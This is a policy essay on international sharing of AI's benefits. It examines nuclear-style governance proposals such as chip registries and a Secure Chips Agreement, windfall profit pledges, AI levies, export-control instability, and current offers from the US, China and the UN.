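Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. It proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and stopping outsiders from undercutting either effort. Chip exports would give the coalition its leverage. Sharing would partly compensate countries for the burden of regulation, so a country that slowed its own developers for safety would still gain from the technology.

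Justen's 2024 proposal for strategic benefit-sharing includes rivals among the recipients. The United States might give a competitor specialised defensive models, such as systems for detecting biological attacks, if the competitor stopped certain kinds of dangerous development and did not steal American models. Justen also describes how an American provider could limit what a recipient gets by offering a model one to three generations old, restricting its answers, monitoring its use or slowing it down. These limits make an offer safer, but a state asked to abandon a serious AI programme may want more, including a say over how the most advanced models are used.

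Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is the most complete copy of the nuclear system. It starts with national law, which would require a company to notify its government and assess the risks before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The company would also have to protect the model from theft, report how it used its data centres and submit the finished model to independent tests. Regulators could eventually block a release.

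An International AI Agency would then align these national rules. Government AI safety institutes would test new models and agree on good methods, which ministers would turn into common standards at AI summits. The agency would first check compliance on paper, by comparing what companies had done with what they had promised. Later it could use remote cryptographic checks that show how much computing is being done without revealing its content. In time it could also send inspectors to the largest data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access by helping countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

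The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate with the agency. Belfield divides it into four stages:

1. Each advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Auditors check at random that chips are where the registry places them. If one is missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
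3. Manufacturers build security into the chips. A chip could answer a timed signal, for example, and a late answer would suggest that someone had moved it far away. Other features could stop buyers from linking chips into a large cluster, or disable a chip unless an outside party kept renewing its approval.
4. Members refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that stays outside the agency or breaks its rules. A state that returns to compliance can buy again.

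The restriction would leave phones and ordinary computers unaffected, because Belfield estimates that advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But the main benefit to a compliant state is permission to buy them. Brazil might value that permission, while Malawi could meet every standard and still be unable to afford a data centre.

The United States has already made narrower bargains of this kind. In November 2025 its Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, or their equivalent, if they met security and reporting requirements. Both buyers were wealthy, and they accepted these conditions without a treaty or international agency.

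### Are advanced chips like enriched uranium?

The comparison with nuclear technology is quite good for AI training. Both uranium enrichment and frontier training need scarce equipment that inspectors can count. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A frontier training run in 2030 would also be hard to hide, because it might use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

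The finished model is much harder to control. If someone steals a kilogram of enriched uranium, the owner has a kilogram less and may notice. A thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place, and others can then make more copies at almost no cost. Chip controls would still limit how many copies a thief could run at once, but a small group might need only one server. An open-weight release spreads a model in the same way, with the developer's consent. The Secure Chips Agreement could therefore slow the creation of dangerous models while doing little about those already in circulation.

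Inspectors also lack a clear line between civilian and harmful AI. Uranium enriched to 4% can fuel a reactor but not a bomb, and instruments can distinguish it from weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 90%. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a criminal break in, and inspectors cannot tell from the model's parameters which will happen. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough proxy for danger. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms let developers build powerful models with less computing. An agency that applied the Oxford framework's non-proliferation pillar would therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as who trains them. This is feasible when a provider runs the model, but it exposes users' private work.

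Providers can also withdraw AI much faster than nuclear technology. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, but India kept the Canadian-supplied reactor running until 2010. An AI company can close an account within hours. Chips fall in between, because they keep working after sales stop unless the supplier has built in a way to disable them. They also become outdated within a few years, which Belfield counts as an advantage, since no state could stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. These features make it safer for frontier states to offer access, but they make the offer less valuable to recipients, who might give up their own AI programmes in exchange for a service that another government can switch off.

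### The charge of an unequal order

The NPT, which gives five nuclear-weapon states a privileged status, originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so non-nuclear states can no longer use the threat of expiry to demand progress on disarmament. Early drafts at the 2026 review conference included the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but negotiators removed or weakened it in the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

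Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse a chip agreement of creating a similar divide, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, but replies that American export controls already divide the world. China cannot end its exclusion by improving its safety rules, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would let states regain access by proving their compliance. The agreement would also be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because a state's status would depend on its conduct and not on whether it had tested a weapon by a certain date.

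That reply holds only if the export controls last, which Belfield expected because both American parties supported them. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A buyer that can get chips by paying a fee has less reason to accept inspections. The reply also leaves open who would enforce the rules against the United States. If the United States failed an inspection, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country they depend on for defence.

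### When sharing makes a race worse

Sharing technology can make competitors more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to study this danger among states that can improve their chances in a technology race by taking more risks. In a hypothetical race, a state far behind might have a 2% chance of winning if it is careful and 4% if it skips safety tests, a gain hardly worth risking a disaster. If the leader then shares its training methods, those chances might rise to 30% and 45%. Skipping the tests would now gain the lagging state 15 percentage points, and the leader, with a closer rival, would have more reason to skip its own.

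Sharing can make a race less intense if the recipient stops competing in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the leader shares knowledge with states that agree not to race. Such a deal can work only if the recipient values what it gets more than its chance of winning, and the leader can check that the recipient has stopped racing. Sharing medical models or profits would make losing less painful without bringing the recipient much closer to the frontier, whereas sharing training methods would also help it catch up.

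Most countries in the Global South are not in the race to build frontier AI, so offering them benefits to leave it would achieve nothing. China has the most to give up. If frontier states shared AI only in exchange for restraint, they would offer the most to China, their strongest rival, and very little to Malawi. Similarly, North Korea was once promised two power reactors, while countries that had never sought a bomb got small technical projects.

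## Who would pay for AI benefit-sharing, and what would make them keep their promises?

Malawi has little data to sell and no frontier AI programme to give up, so any large share it receives would have to come from someone who gets little in return. The two treaties are poor models for raising that money. The Nagoya Protocol leaves the price to be negotiated in each contract, and the IAEA pays for its technical help out of voluntary contributions. Some researchers have suggested drawing on the future profits of AI companies instead.

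### Pledging profits in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extraordinary profits they earn later. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be a binding contract with the body that distributes the money. That body could sue a company that refused to pay.

*The Windfall Clause* suggests that a windfall begins at an annual pre-tax profit of about 1% of world output. World output is well over $100 trillion, so a company would have to earn more than $1 trillion in a year, which none has ever done. Suppose the clause set the threshold at $1.2 trillion and required companies to pay 20% of any profit above it. A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $60 billion, and one with a profit of $200 billion would owe nothing.

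The high threshold helps to make the promise lawful. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that promising a payment the company is unlikely to owe costs shareholders little today. The pledge may also improve the company's relations with staff, customers and governments. For a country like Ethiopia, the clause has an advantage over an American profits tax, because the US government would spend most of the tax revenue on Americans.

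But the clause raises almost nothing in less extreme futures. Ten companies could each earn $500 billion, together about 4% of world output, and all stay below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues propose only nominal payments from companies that come close to it.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, before any money was due under it. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake of about 26% in the company, with the stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises steeply.

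The foundation gains from this change if OpenAI does fairly well, since the cap might never have paid it anything, but loses if profits become enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for. The new arrangement reserves no share for poorer countries. The change also shows the advantage of a contract with an outside party, which a company cannot rewrite whenever it needs to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' returns, but that status does not require them to share any profit.

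### Taxing profit, revenue or use

Governments could impose a levy without waiting for a windfall, but they would have to decide whether to charge it on revenue or profit. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At the Cali Fund's indicative rates, it would owe $17 million for the quarter at 0.1% of revenue, and nothing at 1% of profit.

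Anthropic made an operating profit one quarter and a loss the next, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A levy on profit would therefore miss a fast-growing company for as long as it spent its income on more computing power. Revenue is steadier and harder to reduce through accounting, but a company would have to pay a levy on it even when losing money, and a small developer in Nairobi might not survive the charge. Governments could exempt companies below a certain size. They would also need a rule to avoid charging twice when a cloud company buys access to a model and resells it.

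*Position* (2026) instead proposes taxing AI use by the token. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token. According to the paper, the few countries that host the chips and the leading companies can decide how to tax them, while other governments are left out. Governments could collect a tax on use where the customer lives, so Ethiopia could tax the tokens that Ethiopians buy. But Ethiopian users would probably bear part of the cost, and countries that use little AI would collect very little. India would gain far more than Malawi unless some of the money went into a common pool.

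Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral fund that both AI companies and frontier states would pay into. It would make grants for development, or for the infrastructure people need to use AI. A shared fund would spare each company from designing its own aid programme. If every large developer had to pay, companies could not object that their competitors pay nothing, which is the complaint that has held back the Cali Fund.

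UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a global fund on AI with a $3 billion target. A levy of 0.1% would need $3 trillion of revenue to raise that much in a year, so the rate would have to be higher or governments would have to contribute as well. Dividing the money is difficult too. Equal shares for about 130 developing countries would give each $23 million, or roughly $2,300 per inhabitant of Tuvalu. Equal shares per person would be less than 50 cents each, too little to change anyone's access to AI, though a large country could build something useful with its total.

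### Would markets spread AI anyway?

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit-sharing: it may be redundant, politically intractable or dangerous, it may conflict with frontier states' other aims, and powerful states may use it to coerce weaker ones. Redundancy is the most basic objection, because a fund is unnecessary if everyone will soon be able to afford what it would provide.

In January 2025, a moderate month's use of a leading model, one million tokens in and one million out, cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But the research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $18 would fall to about $1.40 after one year, or 1.3% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. If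 governments took two years to negotiate a subsidy for this service, the same use would by then cost about 11 cents a month, leaving almost nothing to subsidise.

This is a good argument against spending scarce aid on chatbot subscriptions for translation or schoolwork. It does not apply to electricity, phones and internet connections, whose prices fall much more slowly. Dennis and colleagues recommend that frontier states start paying for digital infrastructure now, because it carries little risk and helps even people who never use AI.

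Falling prices also make only older capabilities cheap. The newest models can do more, and an agent working for hours on a task may use many millions of tokens. A low price also doesn't help if the developer will not sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

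The pause also affects customers in rich countries, so it does not by itself widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The gap would widen if a developer gave a withheld model to selected companies at home. If the model were unusually good at finding flaws in software, an American bank with early access could repair its systems, while a bank in Accra would have to wait, perhaps until criminals had a similar model. A year's delay could do that bank serious harm, though it would matter little to a pupil with a homework question.

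### Why promises fail

Governments have often broken simpler promises to poorer countries. Since 1970 the UN has asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target in 2023. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. No court can make a government restore its aid budget, so a finance minister in Malawi has good reason to discount a promise of AI benefits, especially one that depends on several governments and companies each paying their share.

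The promise also becomes harder to keep as AI becomes more valuable. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national strategy, because leading states will be less willing to give up chips, money or access. Recipients would then lose the benefit when it was worth most to them.

Recipients can lose access to AI even when nobody intends to punish them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched the models off for all its customers. It had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and it complained that the order did not specify the security concerns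 (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that American export policy is unstable because of its cost. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, so technology companies had reason not to anger it. By 2024 its share was 19%, and many companies depended on foreign sales. They now lobby against controls that hurt them, and the government alternately tightens and loosens the rules. A small country that relies on American AI has almost no influence over these decisions.

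Dennis and colleagues also worry about deliberate pressure. If a country's clinics and tax office depend on a foreign model, the provider's government could threaten to cut off access unless the country adopts a policy it would otherwise refuse. A frontier state could even restrict trade and then offer to relax the restriction as a form of benefit-sharing, in which case the recipient would be making concessions for something it could previously have bought.

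Recipients therefore want access that nobody can easily withdraw, but such access makes misuse harder to stop. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could help people build biological weapons, and that poorer countries might suffer most from an attack because they have fewer resources to respond. If shared technology also brings more developers into the race to build the most advanced models, companies may test their models less carefully.

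### Making access harder to withdraw

Open-weight models give the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer or its government decides later. The developer can still stop releasing new versions, so the hospital's model may become outdated. Open release also adds a permanent risk, because criminals can keep their copies too and remove the safeguards. That risk is acceptable for a model that reads X-rays, but much less so for one that can help design a pathogen.

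A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on. India offers its researchers and start-ups about 38,000 publicly provided AI processors, according to a summit session covered in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Processors inside the country protect users if a foreign cloud company closes their accounts, but the owner of the processors must keep buying replacements from the same few suppliers. Local control also lets a government train or run harmful systems without outside scrutiny. A supplier could demand monitoring to prevent this, but that would reduce the independence that made local computers attractive.

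*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends a middle course for countries that cannot afford much hardware. Shared public facilities would give computing time to developers in poorer countries, with development banks helping to pay. Workloads would be portable, so a ministry that lost its usual service could resume work with another provider without rebuilding its software. Portability adds little risk of misuse, but it only helps if another provider is willing and able to take the work.

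Binding contracts offer limited protection. A contract with Anthropic might have brought customers compensation in June 2026, but it could not have required the company to defy the US government's order. Commitments from governments therefore matter too. *Reducing global imbalances in AI*, a paper by ten researchers from several institutions, published by ECFR, asks the G7 governments for enforceable guarantees covering computing power, data, models and platforms. They could promise, for example, to give hospitals six months' notice before they lose access. The governments would probably insist on a national security exception, as they do in trade agreements, and the June order would have fallen under it. Without an exception, the guarantee could delay an urgent response to a dangerous model.

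A pooled fund protects recipients against the loss of any one donor, and money already in the fund is safe from a change of government. Future contributions are less secure. In November 2025 the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion from donors and received initial pledges of about $11.3 billion. Cash doesn't spread dangerous capabilities directly, but officials may waste or steal it, and recipients may use it to buy AI that somebody else can switch off.

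For essential services, the safest arrangement is probably to keep an older open-weight model ready on local machines, even if staff normally use a better foreign one. The older model would cost little to run and would add little danger if similar models were already available, but it would not give the country any claim to the most advanced models.

### What governments are offering

Few current offers include money for poorer countries. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) to AI for development in Africa. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects on the continent.

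The main American programme is designed to sell AI abroad. From April to June 2026 the International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications for "trusted partners". It received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose the first 33 packages in November. American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments and customers. Successful applicants get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, and since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for single deals.

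A referral is not a grant, and past financing was small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export bank approved nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals would not count as benefit-sharing.

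The Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei market a similar product, "AI in a box", which combines chips, cloud services and trained models for buyers with less technical expertise, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By November it had 38 founding members, according to a Foreign Ministry statement reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

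The organisation's stated aims include AI that is safe, fair and of benefit to all humanity. China's most concrete offer is narrower. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Divided among about 130 countries, that is fewer than eight people per country each year. The training would still be useful to a small ministry with no AI specialists, and China could not take the knowledge back.

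The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 produced a declaration supporting wider access to AI resources and locally relevant innovation, with more than 90 signatories, including the United States and China. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the declaration's commitments are voluntary and that it provides no way to track whether countries fulfil them. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, so when a new host takes over, nobody is responsible for checking whether the previous year's promises were kept.

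At the UN, Guterres's proposed fund has a target of $3 billion, and contributions would be voluntary. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion and cannot require anyone to pay. Two civil-society networks used it to call for publicly available computing resources, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. They also want AI cooperation to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. In climate law, this principle means that all states share a problem, but those that did more to cause it or can better afford to solve it should do more. Applied to AI, it would give poorer countries a claim to benefits that does not depend on what they can trade, but the networks cannot bind any government to it.

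The G20 has moved away from redistribution. In September 2025 the United States rejected a declaration by the group's digital ministers, so South Africa issued it as a chair's statement instead, according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025). A year later, under an American presidency, ministers reached a consensus on innovation-friendly policy, workforce training, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Three weeks afterwards, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* (2026), a research paper that does not commit any G20 government to provide computing power.
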